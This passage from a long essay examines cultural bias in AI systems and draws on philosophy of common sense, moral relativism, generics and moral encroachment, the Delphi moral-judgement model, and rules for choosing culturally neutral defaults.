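Most of these remedies depend on knowing which culture is relevant, and users often don't mention it. A system could guess it from the conversation, since Miao and colleagues found that models can identify a user's country from only a hint or two.

Real users' cultures are harder to guess than those in Miao and colleagues' study, which counted only the country each hint was planted for. Someone who mentions a French shop may be a tourist or an immigrant. Miao and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to a guessed culture can reinforce stereotypes and fail people who belong to two cultures. A name is no better a guide, since it may reflect where someone's grandparents lived. Language is often too broad to identify a culture. None of the four models in Eriksson and colleagues' study reproduced the difference in norms between Algeria and Saudi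 Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

Asking the user avoids the guess but takes an extra turn. It is worth doing when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

In the earlier example of a model that gives "white" a probability of 68%, always answering "white" is wrong 32% of the time. Asking the user is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about three times as bad as the inconvenience of a question. A mistake would be that bad for someone buying a dress for a wedding, but probably not for someone doing a crossword.

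There is little evidence on whether models ask at the right time. GPT-4o often declined to answer when nothing indicated the country, but declining is less helpful than asking. The recipe experiment that MBZUAI describes showed only that some models ask better questions than others.

The system could also give several answers, such as "white in much of Europe, often red in India". This works well for the color of a wedding dress, but an answer about mealtimes could be a page long. The model can also list only the customs it knows, so this approach can't make up for a coverage gap. People from a culture that the model knows little about would not find their own customs in the list.

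### Which faults the remedies address

| Remedy | Fault it mainly addresses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from the web | Coverage gap | Outsiders' stereotypes, errors that the model repeats |
| Statements from a model | Default bias | Untraceable errors, little new knowledge |
| Naming the culture | Default bias | Caricatures, worse answers for some countries |
| Stating the norm | Coverage gap | False norms override what the model knows |
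| Training on more cultures | Coverage gap | More gullibility, or more resistance to true norms |
| Asking or giving several answers | Default bias | Extra turns, longer answers |

A user who knows which country matters can reduce the bias most easily by naming the country. Describing the custom works even better if the description is right. Neither helps a user who doesn't realise that the answer depends on the country. For them, the developer has to change the model or have it ask which country they mean.

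These remedies aren't aimed at prejudice, and several could make it worse by supplying more generalisations about groups. Filtering can help, although removing negative and positive triples from ConceptNet barely changed COMeT's output. Raters found only about 1% of CANDLE's statements offensive, compared with 18% in an earlier collection drawn from social media. But if that rate holds for all of CANDLE's 60,000 summaries, about 600 of them are offensive. A statement can also stereotype a group without being offensive. In a small sample of Tonga and colleagues' statements about weddings and death, two Japanese raters found overgeneralisations in 20% of the Japanese-language statements and 8% of the English ones. The papers on CANDLE, MANGO and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph all advise against using these collections in real products without further checks.

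## When is a culture's common sense mistaken, and when is it only different?

People rarely think of their common sense as a set of opinions, because they assume anyone can see that it is true. In *El sentido común como sistema cultural* (1994), the Spanish edition of his 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", Clifford Geertz argued that this is an illusion. Everybody agrees that rain makes you wet. Most people would add, as if it were the same sort of fact, that you should get out of it, but a sensible person could reject that advice because they think braving the weather is good for the character.

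Geertz took several examples from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande of central Africa. A Zande boy hurt his foot on a tree root and the cut became infected. Evans-Pritchard told him he should have looked where he was going. The boy replied that he had looked, and that cuts normally heal quickly, so there must have been witchcraft. An experienced potter whose pot cracked also blamed witchcraft, because he had chosen good clay, picked out the stones and abstained from sex the night before. When a beginner's pot cracked, people blamed inexperience.

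According to Geertz, the Azande blamed witchcraft when their ordinary explanations failed, which let them keep those explanations. One Zande potter listed removing stones from the clay and abstaining from sex the night before as if both precautions were equally obvious. Stones do make clay crack, but sex has no effect on a pot.

How obvious a belief feels is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true, and so is whether people mock it. Evans-Pritchard thought the potter's talk of witchcraft was nonsense, and the Azande found his question just as absurd when he asked whether the sick potter had eaten too many bananas.

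Geertz concluded that common sense can't be defined by its content, which varies too much, and that only its style is the same everywhere. People treat it as natural, practical, plain and open to anyone with a working mind. They also tolerate contradictions in it, as English speakers do with "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Geertz said he wanted to explain the authority of common sense, not to destroy it. His later essay *Anti Anti Relativism* opposes the critics of relativism without committing him to defending it. He compared himself to people who oppose restrictions on abortion without thinking abortion a wonderful thing.

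### Does common sense keep its authority if it varies?

Philosophers who defended common sense already knew that it varied. In *Judgment*, part of a 1785 book, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid retold Lord Shaftesbury's story about friends who kept appealing to common sense in an argument. Eventually one of them asked what it was. If it meant whatever most people think, he said, it would change as often as people did. And if British ideas about government were common sense, Turkish and French ones had to be wrong, although much of the world accepted them.

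Reid thought this speech contained everything anyone could say against common sense. He answered by narrowing his defense to first principles, which people can judge without special training or a chain of argument. Examples are that there is a material world, that every change has a cause, and that some conduct is right and some wrong. He suggested several signs of a real first principle: children believe it before anyone could have taught it to them, nobody can manage daily life without it, and people of all nations and periods accept it.

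He thought universal agreement supports a belief without making it true, just as colleagues who check a mathematician's proof give the mathematician good reason for confidence but don't make the proof correct. Everyone could be wrong about a first principle, but only if something had misled everyone. An error confined to one group could come from something particular to that group, such as its education or loyalty to a party.

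Beliefs about the colour of a wedding dress fail all of Reid's tests. Children have to learn them, people can live without them, and nations disagree about them. Variation in wedding colours therefore doesn't undermine his position, because he never defended such beliefs.

In *A Defence of Common Sense*, G. E. Moore (1925) also limited his defence to a list of statements that he claimed to know with certainty, including that he had a body, that the earth had existed for many years before his birth, and that other people had had experiences. Some philosophers said that these were only common beliefs, which nobody could know to be true. Moore replied that these philosophers contradicted themselves, because saying confidently that a belief is common means claiming to know that many other people exist, which is one of the things they said nobody could know.

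This argument works only for a few very basic beliefs. If many people believe that brides wear white, it follows that people exist, but not that brides wear white. Moore accepted this limit. He called the phrase "Common Sense beliefs" "extraordinarily vague" and admitted that many such beliefs might be false.

So common sense still has authority, but mainly where it doesn't vary between cultures. Almost none of that shared common sense is about weddings, meals or manners. On those subjects, we have to ask what kind of claim someone is making.

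### When adding a place settles the matter

Suppose a French woman says wedding dresses are white and an Indian woman says they are red. If each adds the name of her country, both statements can be true and the women no longer disagree.

A social convention, such as the colour of a wedding dress, can't be factually wrong, but people can be mistaken about what the convention is. An American who sincerely believes that diners in Japan leave a tip is wrong. People can also misjudge their own society, as when someone in India assumes that the whole country celebrates a festival that only their region does.

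A culture's common sense can be mistaken when it is about facts. Until the mid-2010s, many South Koreans believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running could kill. Newspapers reported such deaths in summer, and in 2006 a government-funded consumer agency counted 20 cases of suffocation from fans and air conditioners over three years. Some people thought the fan displaced the oxygen in the room, but a fan only moves air around and doesn't change how much oxygen the sleeper uses. Others thought it chilled the sleeper to death, but a summer bedroom is too warm for the breeze to cause fatal hypothermia.

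Compare three statements:

1. Many South Koreans have believed that a fan in a closed room can kill.
2. In South Korea, a fan in a closed room can kill.
3. A fan in a closed room can kill.

The first is true and the other two are false. A place name can make a factual claim true only if the thing it describes differs between places. Fans work the same way everywhere, so adding "in South Korea" doesn't help, but adding "in Japan" to "pumpkins are green" does, because the pumpkins there are different.

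Agreement doesn't show that a belief is true either. Suppose that 90% of people in a country believe that fans kill, and 90% correctly predict that most others believe it. The claim would score about 0.85 on Whiting and Watts's measure of commonsensicality, well above the typical claim in their American study, even though it is false. Many Italians and Germans have similar worries about draughts, but agreement across countries wouldn't make the claim true.

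A false belief can also support a real custom. The consumer agency advised people to set a timer on their fans. If many did, "South Koreans set a timer before going to sleep" would be a true statement about a convention, even though the reason for it was wrong.

Calling a belief false should depend on evidence, not on whether it sounds strange to outsiders. Some beliefs are hard to test. Geertz describes a Javanese family who said a boy fell from a tree because his dead grandfather's spirit pushed him. Researchers can test a claim about the oxygen in a bedroom by measuring it, but it is much less clear what they could measure to test the family's explanation. Adding "in Java" to the explanation wouldn't make it true, since the family were describing what had happened to the boy, not a local custom.

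### The same facts, judged differently

Beliefs about how to treat people often combine facts with values. Geertz discusses Robert Edgerton's comparison of attitudes towards intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. Americans reacted with horror and pressed them to become men or women, sometimes through surgery. The Navajo honoured them and put them in charge of family property. The Pokot of Kenya regarded them as God's mistakes, like cracked pots. These accounts are old (the Navajo research dates from the 1930s), and attitudes may have changed a lot since.

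Some of these beliefs were about matters of fact. The Navajo thought that contact with intersex animals made sheep and goats give more milk, which a farmer could test. The Pokot said that intersex people couldn't have children. But they also judged such people useless, which depended partly on how much they valued children, and no fertility test could establish that. If two societies agreed on all the facts and still disagreed about how to treat someone, would one of them have to be wrong?

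According to a familiar argument, a culture's common sense is never mistaken, only different. *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels and Rachels, 2019) introduces this argument with the story of the Persian king Darius, who knew that the Greeks burned their dead fathers and that the Callatians, a people in India, ate theirs. When he asked each group what it would take for them to adopt the other's practice, both were appalled. Many people conclude from such stories that morality is only a matter of custom.

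University of Maryland's *James Rachels*, a set of notes on the chapter, gives the argument in two forms. One moves directly from the first line below to the last, and the other adds the premise in the middle:

1. Moral codes differ between cultures.
2. If moral codes differ between cultures, no moral claim is objectively true.
3. Therefore, no moral claim is objectively true.

Without the second line, the argument is invalid, because its premise is about what people believe and its conclusion is about what is the case, according to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press. The second line makes the argument valid but needs its own defense. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no right answer, since South Koreans disagreed with other people about fans and there was still a right answer. A relativist has to explain why morality is different.

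The conclusion could still be true, so Rachels also objected to its consequences. If a society's code determines what is right in that society, nobody could correctly say that one of its rules was wrong, and no change to the code could be an improvement. A determined relativist could accept both consequences, but would find it harder to say which society's code applies to someone who belongs to several groups. A woman in Chennai might be South Indian, Indian, Christian and a doctor, and these groups may have different rules.

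### Better arguments for relativism

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguished three views called moral relativism. Normative moral relativism holds that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. Moral judgment relativism is about meaning, and holds that "that was wrong" implicitly refers to a set of standards, as in "that was wrong by our standards". Meta-ethical relativism is about truth or justification, and holds that two conflicting moral judgments can both be correct.

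The word "ultimate" is important in the first view. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* has a formal version, in which a moral demand D applies to one person, A, but not to another, B. Two further conditions must hold:

- some other moral demands do apply to B;
- no other demand D′ applies to both of them and explains the difference by their circumstances.

Britain and France have different driving rules, but neither country is mistaken. British drivers should keep left and French drivers should keep right because everyone should drive on the side that others use. Many differences in manners are probably similar. Bringing a gift in Japan and not bringing one in Finland may both be ways of being considerate to a host. Even the Greeks, who burned their dead parents, and the Callatians, who ate theirs, may have agreed that children should honour them.

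A better candidate for an ultimate moral difference is Barrett and colleagues' finding that people in Los Angeles blamed accidents much less than deliberate wrongs, while people on Yasawa in Fiji hardly distinguished between them. But perhaps both groups would accept that people should assign blame in whatever way best keeps the peace, and one way works better in a city and another in a village. Surveys of people's judgements can't easily rule out this explanation, so they can't show that a moral difference is ultimate.

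Harman defended relativism without relying on surveys. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he held that a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or reject it only out of ignorance. A fully informed person who doesn't accept a demand therefore isn't subject to it. He thought that morality grows out of people's agreements, plans and conventions, which would explain why it motivates them. This is a real defence because it gives a reason why morality should differ from facts about fans.

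Harman's view also has the awkward result that a cruel person who understands exactly what cruelty does to its victims, and doesn't care, has no obligation to stop. Harman could still call such a person evil, but couldn't say that they ought to have acted differently. His view also makes it hard to explain moral education. Parents who tell a small child that it is wrong to hit people seem to be right even if the child doesn't yet accept the rule.

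David Wong defended a more limited relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argued that moralities serve functions, such as helping people to cooperate and to manage their own conflicting desires. Human nature limits which moralities can serve these functions, so some are inadequate, but more than one can be adequate. One might emphasise duties to family and community and another the rights of individuals, and neither would have to be mistaken.

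Martha Nussbaum argued against relativism in *Non-Relative Virtues* (1988). All human beings, she wrote, face certain problems, including fear of death, bodily appetites and the division of scarce goods. Courage, moderation and justice are names for handling these problems well, whatever that turns out to involve. She borrowed an analogy from Aristotle, in which people everywhere hear a noise in the clouds and call it thunder, then offer competing explanations of it. In the same way, two societies with different ideas of courage are giving rival answers to one question, and one answer may be better.

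Nussbaum also thought the right action could depend on local circumstances, so she and Wong could agree about many particular customs. But Wong expected several complete moralities to remain after we have allowed for circumstances and ruled out bad answers, and thought that each could be true. Nussbaum saw no reason to stop asking which is best just because several remained.

### Do some norms hold everywhere?

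If some norms are universal, the first premise of the argument from disagreement is at least exaggerated. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reports a search for such norms in 60 societies. The researchers theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

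The researchers used an archive of reports by anthropologists and others, which had at least 1,200 pages on each of the 60 societies in their sample. The societies came from six regions of the world. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where a report described open theft as admirable because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

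This is strong evidence that few societies condemn these behaviours outright. Raters agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, and poorly on fairness. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph showed approval at all, and no rater saw approval where another saw disapproval. Such mistakes would change the number of observations without turning positive observations negative.

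The study found an average of 4.4 of the seven norms per society, and only one in at least one society. Each norm therefore had evidence from about 38 of the 60 societies on average (60 × 4.4 / 7). If p is the share of all societies that reject a norm, the chance of finding no such society among 38 is (1 − p)³⁸, which is 5% when p is about 0.08. So even if the sample was random and the reports were complete, as many as one society in 13 might reject a typical norm on the list.

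The method also made approval easy to find, because a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive judgement. The categories were broad, too. Reciprocity included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that admired vengeance and one that admired forgiveness would both have supported the theory. Societies can agree on a norm this general and still disagree about what someone should do in a particular situation.

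Norms can also conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which two of the seven norms conflicted, half of them about choosing between family and group. Two societies could accept the whole list and give opposite answers about what a man should do when his brother has robbed a neighbour. The list also leaves out rules about food, sex and purity unless they affect cooperation, and some of the best-known differences between cultures involve such rules.

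Curry and colleagues conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". David Hume thought that people everywhere admired certain virtues, while John Locke thought that almost every moral rule was rejected by some society. Their conclusion is fair as a claim about what people approve of. An article on ProSocial World (2018) goes further, stating that "everyone agrees" that cooperating is right. Curry and colleagues studied reports about societies, so their results can't show what everyone in those societies thought.

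Agreement on these norms also can't establish that they are true, any more than disagreement could establish that there is no moral truth. Reid would have given the agreement some weight, unless something could have misled everyone. Curry and colleagues' own theory suggests that evolution could have. If it favoured people who approved of cooperation, people everywhere would approve of cooperation whether or not there were any moral truths. This possibility makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

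### What should a knowledge system record?

For conventions, a knowledge system can record the practice and the group, such as "brides in India often wear red", without judging whether the practice is right. For factual claims, it should also record whether the claim is true. For example, many South Koreans have believed that sleeping with a fan on can kill. A user who asks whether this is safe needs to learn that it is, so the entry should include both the belief and the fact that it is false.

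For evaluative norms, what the system should add depends on which philosopher is right. The table uses the example of blame for accidents.

| Position | What the system would add to a report of each group's view |
|---|---|
| The relativism that Rachels criticised | Each rule is correct in the society that holds it |
| Harman | Each rule binds the people who accept it, or who reject it only out of ignorance |
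| Wong | Both rules may be correct, if each belongs to an adequate morality |
| Nussbaum | The rules are rival answers to one question, and one may be better even after allowing for circumstances |
| Reid | If the rules really conflict, at least one is mistaken |

Reid's row follows from his view that moral judgments, like perceptual ones, can be true or false, as Rysiew (2018) explains in *Reid, Thomas (1710–1796)*.

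All five could accept the description of how people in Los Angeles and on Yasawa judge accidents. A system that stores only this description avoids taking sides, and it can fully answer a user who is curious about Fiji. It is less useful to someone who asks whether to forgive a friend for an accident, because they want advice and would get a survey result. To give advice, the system has to rely on some norm, and it may not state which one.

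Before applying any of this, a system would also need to separate the factual and moral parts of a claim. "Intersex people bring good fortune" combines a prediction about wealth with a reason to honour someone, and a single triple would store both as one fact. The prediction could be false even if the Navajo were right to honour intersex people. A belief that demeans people can likewise combine a false claim about a group with a judgement that its members deserve less respect.

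## Should a system repeat a widely shared belief that demeans people?

In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) use this example in *A Word on Machine Ethics* to argue that a majority's moral judgement can be wrong. A system that learns what people in these places take for granted will learn the prejudice along with local customs. It could then assert the belief, report that people hold it, or leave it out. Local custom can make "red" the right answer to what colour a wedding dress is, but a low opinion of Roma isn't right just because many people share it.

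### Generalisations that need little evidence

Many demeaning beliefs are generics, such as "lawyers are dishonest". Generics are hard to check because their truth doesn't depend on a fixed percentage. Most people accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although about 70% of books are.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie tried to explain this in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017). She argued that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which is especially quick to generalise about danger. On her account, people will accept a generic about a dangerous property after a few cases, or even one, if they think the group has a hidden shared nature and that belonging to it predicts the property well. They accept that sharks attack bathers because they assume that a shark that has never met a bather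 would attack one if it could. Nobody concludes that office chairs explode after one explodes and kills someone, but some people conclude that Muslims are terrorists after an attack by one Muslim. Leslie considers this false because being a Muslim is a poor predictor of terrorism, but people who imagine that Muslims share a hidden nature don't notice the mistake.

A generic can also seem to explain people's behaviour. Wodak and Leslie discuss a father who, when the maid doesn't come to work, tells his children that black people are unreliable. They argue that, besides making a claim about frequency, he implies that black people are essentially different from white people and that this difference explains the maid's absence.

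Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, doubts that replacing generics with statements about "many" or "most" members of a group would help much. The experiments that Leslie relied on mostly compared generics with statements about one individual, so they don't show that "many" is any safer. Saul recalls a shopkeeper who told her that many Asian men are abusive to women. That is true of men of every ethnicity, but by mentioning only one, the shopkeeper implied that ethnicity was relevant.

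Generics can also help fight prejudice. Saul's examples include "black people face discrimination" and, for children, "girls play football". A filter that removed every generic about a social group would delete these too, but keep the shopkeeper's remark.

### Do higher stakes require better evidence?

Some unflattering generalisations are statistically accurate. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at a Washington club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, and philosophers who discuss the case usually suppose that nearly all the black people at the club were attendants, which would mean the statistics supported her guess that he was one.

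Rima Basu argues that a belief like this can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. She and others defend moral encroachment, the view that people need more evidence for a belief when holding it could wrong someone. A simple model comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that the belief is true, W the cost of wrongly accepting it, and M the cost of wrongly failing to accept it. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)W < pM, or

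p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly accepting the belief is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability above 50% is enough to justify accepting it. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 95%, so a generalisation that is right 90% of the time isn't enough.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger adds that such generalisations keep harming the same people. Suppose a hospital employs 100 women, 90 as nurses and ten as doctors, and each meets 50 new patients. If every patient assumes that every woman is a nurse, they will make 500 mistakes, all about the doctors, who will each face 50. If those 500 mistakes were spread randomly among all the women, each would face about five.

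Georgi Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) defends evidentialism, the rival view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. On this view, something else must explain what is wrong in these cases. Often the believer has reasoned badly. Franklin recalled that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, so the woman had overlooked good evidence that he wasn't one. Gardiner also discusses the belief that a woman at a firm is *probably* an administrative assistant, because most women there are. Raising the standard of evidence doesn't obviously rule this out, since "probably" already allows for exceptions. Gardiner thinks the moral problem lies in the wider understanding surrounding the belief, including what a person notices about women at work and how they interpret it.

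This dispute matters less for a machine than for a person, because a system's answer is an action by its developer that affects people, and evidentialists agree that harm matters when judging actions. A system can also do much more harm than a person. If it applies a generalisation to a million people and the generalisation is accurate for 90% of them, it will be wrong about 100,000. If many employers use the same system, the same error may affect the same people wherever they apply.

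Both sides could therefore accept a strict standard for guesses about individuals, but the standard should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A medical system that suggests a sickle-cell test partly because of someone's ancestry risks only an unnecessary blood test, so a low probability is enough to justify the suggestion. Giving someone an accurate group statistic they asked for is also different from using it to guess a stranger's job.

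### Customs that burden a group's own members

Some beliefs demean members of the society that holds them. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised the idea that liberal states should give minority cultures special rights to preserve their ways of life. She argued that defenders of such rights treated each culture as a single unit and paid too little attention to home life, where many customs give men control over women. For example, France allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country during the 1980s. Some of the wives later told reporters that polygamy had been barely tolerable in Africa and was unbearable in France.

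Okin concluded that a group's leaders, who are mostly older men, can't be trusted to speak for its women. She wanted women to take part in any negotiation over group rights, especially younger women, because older women often help enforce the group's customs. More controversially, she suggested that women in a very patriarchal minority culture might be better off if that culture died out or, preferably, changed.

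Several critics replied in the same book. Azizah al-Hibri accused Okin of judging other people's religions from outside and confusing religion with culture. Bonnie Honig argued that customs can have several meanings, and that a veil that looks like a sign of submission may help a woman move freely in public. Will Kymlicka agreed with much of Okin's argument but thought group rights could be compatible with feminism. He supported rights that protect a minority from the larger society and opposed those that let the minority restrict its own members.

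Okin worried that male elders would misrepresent what women want, and Honig worried that Western feminists would. Both worries are reasons to ask the women themselves, but tests that count raters' votes can fail to do this. Suppose that 90% of men and 30% of women in a society think a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job. If half of the raters are women, 60% of raters will agree with the rule, and a test that requires agreement from three quarters will drop the question. If only a fifth are women, 78% will agree and the rule will become the gold answer. A model could then lose marks for saying that most women disagree.

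What researchers ask also matters. The women may all know that their neighbours expect them to get permission and still think the rule unjust. A test could ask about both the expectation and the rater's own opinion, as Whiting and Watts did, and report the results separately for men and women. Okin's distinction between older and younger women suggests that even separating men from women may be too coarse.

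### Delphi and the move from opinion to verdict

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it by further training UNICORN, an existing language model for answering commonsense questions, on 1.7 million examples called the Commonsense Norm Bank (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of these examples began as situations described on Reddit or in an advice column. Paid workers wrote rules about the situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 am. Jiang and colleagues split each rule into an action and a judgement, and trained Delphi to produce the judgement from the action.

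Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples. Its answers also changed with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist and sexist verdicts from the public version of Delphi. It also considered it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Within days, the website added a disclaimer.

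Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a description of people's moral views. Talat and colleagues object that a program that answers "it's wrong" is telling people how to behave, whatever its makers intended. They also object to treating the most common judgement as the correct one. The average of many people's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has a definite weight and individual errors cancel out. Talat and colleagues think morality isn't like this. Even if it were, averaging wouldn't remove a prejudice that most of the crowd shared.

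Talat and colleagues also worry that nobody can argue with Delphi's verdicts, a situation they call "populism without democracy". Delphi gives no reasons, and no particular person holds the views it expresses or answers for them. Societies have abandoned some of their worst beliefs, such as the belief that slavery was justified, because people challenged them.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can describe popular opinion without endorsing it. The World Values Survey reports what people in many countries think is right, and nobody assumes its organisers agree with all of it. Jiang and colleagues also oppose using Delphi as a source of moral advice. They note that conflicting opinions can be a useful starting point for ethics, since philosophers often begin with inconsistent intuitions and revise them until they fit together.

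The comparison with the survey is weak because a survey reports what percentage of people in a country gave each answer, while Delphi just answered "it's wrong". Jiang and colleagues give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive statement and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one. By their standard, Delphi's answers were prescriptive.

In one experiment, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those about rich, poor and other economic groups. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have reflected people lacking these rights in practice, while others may have reflected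 prejudice, and a user who saw only Delphi's answer couldn't tell which.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is clearer about whose opinions Delphi learned. It describes Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of participants in the United States, most of them white and educated. One of Delphi's errors was to label eating with the left hand in India as normal.

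The researchers also tried to correct Delphi's prejudices. Extra training on topics such as race and gender reduced disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult cases that users had submitted, but fell by 2% on the Norm Bank. Some of that loss may be error, but the two aims can also conflict. If most people in a crowd share a prejudice, a model can't both predict their judgements accurately and reject the prejudice in its own answers, unless it keeps the prediction and the verdict separate.

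Tests of newer models can have the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements. A model would score lower on such a test for rejecting a prejudice that the test's raters shared.

### Is "many people there believe it" enough?

A system can avoid Delphi's mistake by saying "in this society, many people hold that…". How people understand this depends on what they asked. If a student asks about attitudes towards Roma, "many people here distrust them" is a relevant answer. If a landlord asks whether to rent to a Roma family, the same sentence sounds like a warning. The landlord will assume that the system mentioned the distrust because it should affect the decision, which is Saul's point about relevance.

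Readers may also forget the qualification. Saul cites work by Leslie and others noting that people often remember other kinds of statement as generics, so a reader could easily remember "many people here distrust Roma" as "people here distrust Roma". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. An accurate report of a prejudice could therefore make it seem more acceptable. None of this evidence comes from people reading a chatbot's answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

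A system's report of what a group believes may also be false. Liu and colleagues took 338 social norms, most of which people from the countries concerned had rated as highly stereotypical, and asked GPT-4o to rate their accuracy in the role of a person from each of four countries. In the Chinese role, it mostly disagreed that "it is bad to work all of the time", while Chinese raters moderately agreed. An answer stating that Chinese people see nothing wrong with constant work would have misrepresented them, even if it only claimed to describe their opinion. Some of these raters were living in English-speaking countries, though, and people in China might have answered differently.

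GPT-4o also predicted that Indians would strongly approve of marrying within one's own religion. The Indian raters did approve, although they also considered the norm stereotypical. Liu and colleagues treat both results as signs of hidden stereotypes, but the second prediction was accurate, and a stereotype can still be a fair report of majority opinion.

A better answer would cite a survey of how many people hold the belief, explain whether the factual part of it is true, and include what the people it describes say about themselves. The most useful facts for the landlord are that the neighbours' opinion is not evidence about this family and that rejecting tenants for their ethnic origin is illegal in the European Union.

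### What a system loses if it deletes these beliefs

A system with no information about demeaning beliefs couldn't explain why a joke about Roma is offensive, or warn a Roma traveller about the hostility they might meet. In *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) argue that a machine should have information about people's stereotypes without treating them as true. They had people rate 441 actions, mostly from everyday life, on a scale from −2 (typically feminine) to 2 (typically masculine). Becoming a nurse scored −2, catching a football scored 2 and resolving a problem scored 0.

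A score like this records what people expect of men and women without asserting that the expectation is right. The researchers warn that without such a record, stereotypes can remain hidden among ordinary facts. These expectations are harder to collect automatically. Herdağdelen and Baroni tried to predict people's ratings from text, partly by comparing how often men and women on Twitter mentioned each action, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.47 with the ratings.

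Delphi provides some evidence that labelled examples of prejudice are useful. About 28,000 of its training examples involved social media posts, labelled for whether posting them was offensive. After a little further training, it detected hate speech 4% to 6% better than the best alternative that Jiang and colleagues tested. But the other models hadn't trained on any of the Norm Bank, so Delphi's advantage may have come from its more general moral training.

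Preventing a model from stating stereotypes doesn't necessarily remove them. GPT-4o wrote norms for Liu and colleagues that were less stereotypical than the ones people wrote, but the model still relied on a stereotype when predicting what Chinese people think about work. A developer who checked only the norms it wrote could easily have missed this.

Prejudice can also come from text that contains no demeaning statements. Saul describes news reports that mention a criminal's race when the person is black but not when the person is white. Each report may be accurate, but together they lead readers to associate black people with crime. A language model trained on the reports could learn the same association, and filtering the text one sentence at a time would not prevent this.

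## By what rule could one decide which cultural biases to accept?

Developers can't consider every belief in every society separately, so they need a rule, and it has to work for very different kinds of belief. These four questions make useful test cases, assuming that the user names no country:

1. Which side of the road do people drive on?
2. What colour is a wedding dress?
3. Can sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running kill you?
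4. Should a wife obey her husband?

The right answers to the first two vary from place to place. The third belief was common in South Korea but is false everywhere. The fourth is still common. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in 2022 that nearly nine in ten Indian adults agreed that a wife must always obey her husband. Women agreed almost as often as men. In the same survey, about eight in ten people thought it was very important that women have the same rights as men.

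### Equal accuracy for every culture

People in Iran and the United States may use a chatbot for the same things, so it seems unfair that GPT-4 did much worse on Shen and colleagues' questions about Iran. A simple rule would require a system to be equally accurate about every culture.

Taken literally, this rule favours a model that scores 44% on both countries over one that scores 90% and 60%, even though the first model is worse for both. Raising the lowest score as far as possible would be better, but developers would still have to decide which groups to count as cultures. If India counts as one culture, a model can do well by learning what most Indians do, but if its regions count separately, the model also has to learn regional customs, such as when shops in East India offer discounts.

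Equal accuracy also addresses only gaps in what a model knows. A model could know which side of the road every country drives on and still answer "the right" to everyone who asks. And the rule depends on where the gold answers come from. A test that took them from agreement among South Koreans in 2006 might have rewarded a model for falsely warning people that sleeping in a closed room with a fan running can kill them.

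### Following the numbers

When a system has no information about the user, the most common answer will be wrong for the fewest people. This is a good argument for choosing the default by population, a rule that also counts everyone equally, wherever they live.

About a third of the world's people live in countries that drive on the left. A system that always answers "the right" is therefore wrong for about a third of users, if its users are typical of the world. It could instead answer in proportion, choosing "left" a third of the time. That would spread the mistakes more evenly between the two groups, but there would be more of them:

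1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or about 44%

Always giving the most common answer makes fewer mistakes, but the same people get the wrong answer every time.

The result also depends on whom the developer counts. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so if those were the only two countries, a default based on population would be a red wedding dress. If the developer instead counted users, a service with 100 million American users and 50 million Indian ones would default to white. Counting users can also reinforce the existing default, because a product that works best for Americans will attract more Americans, and the developer can then cite them to justify the American default.

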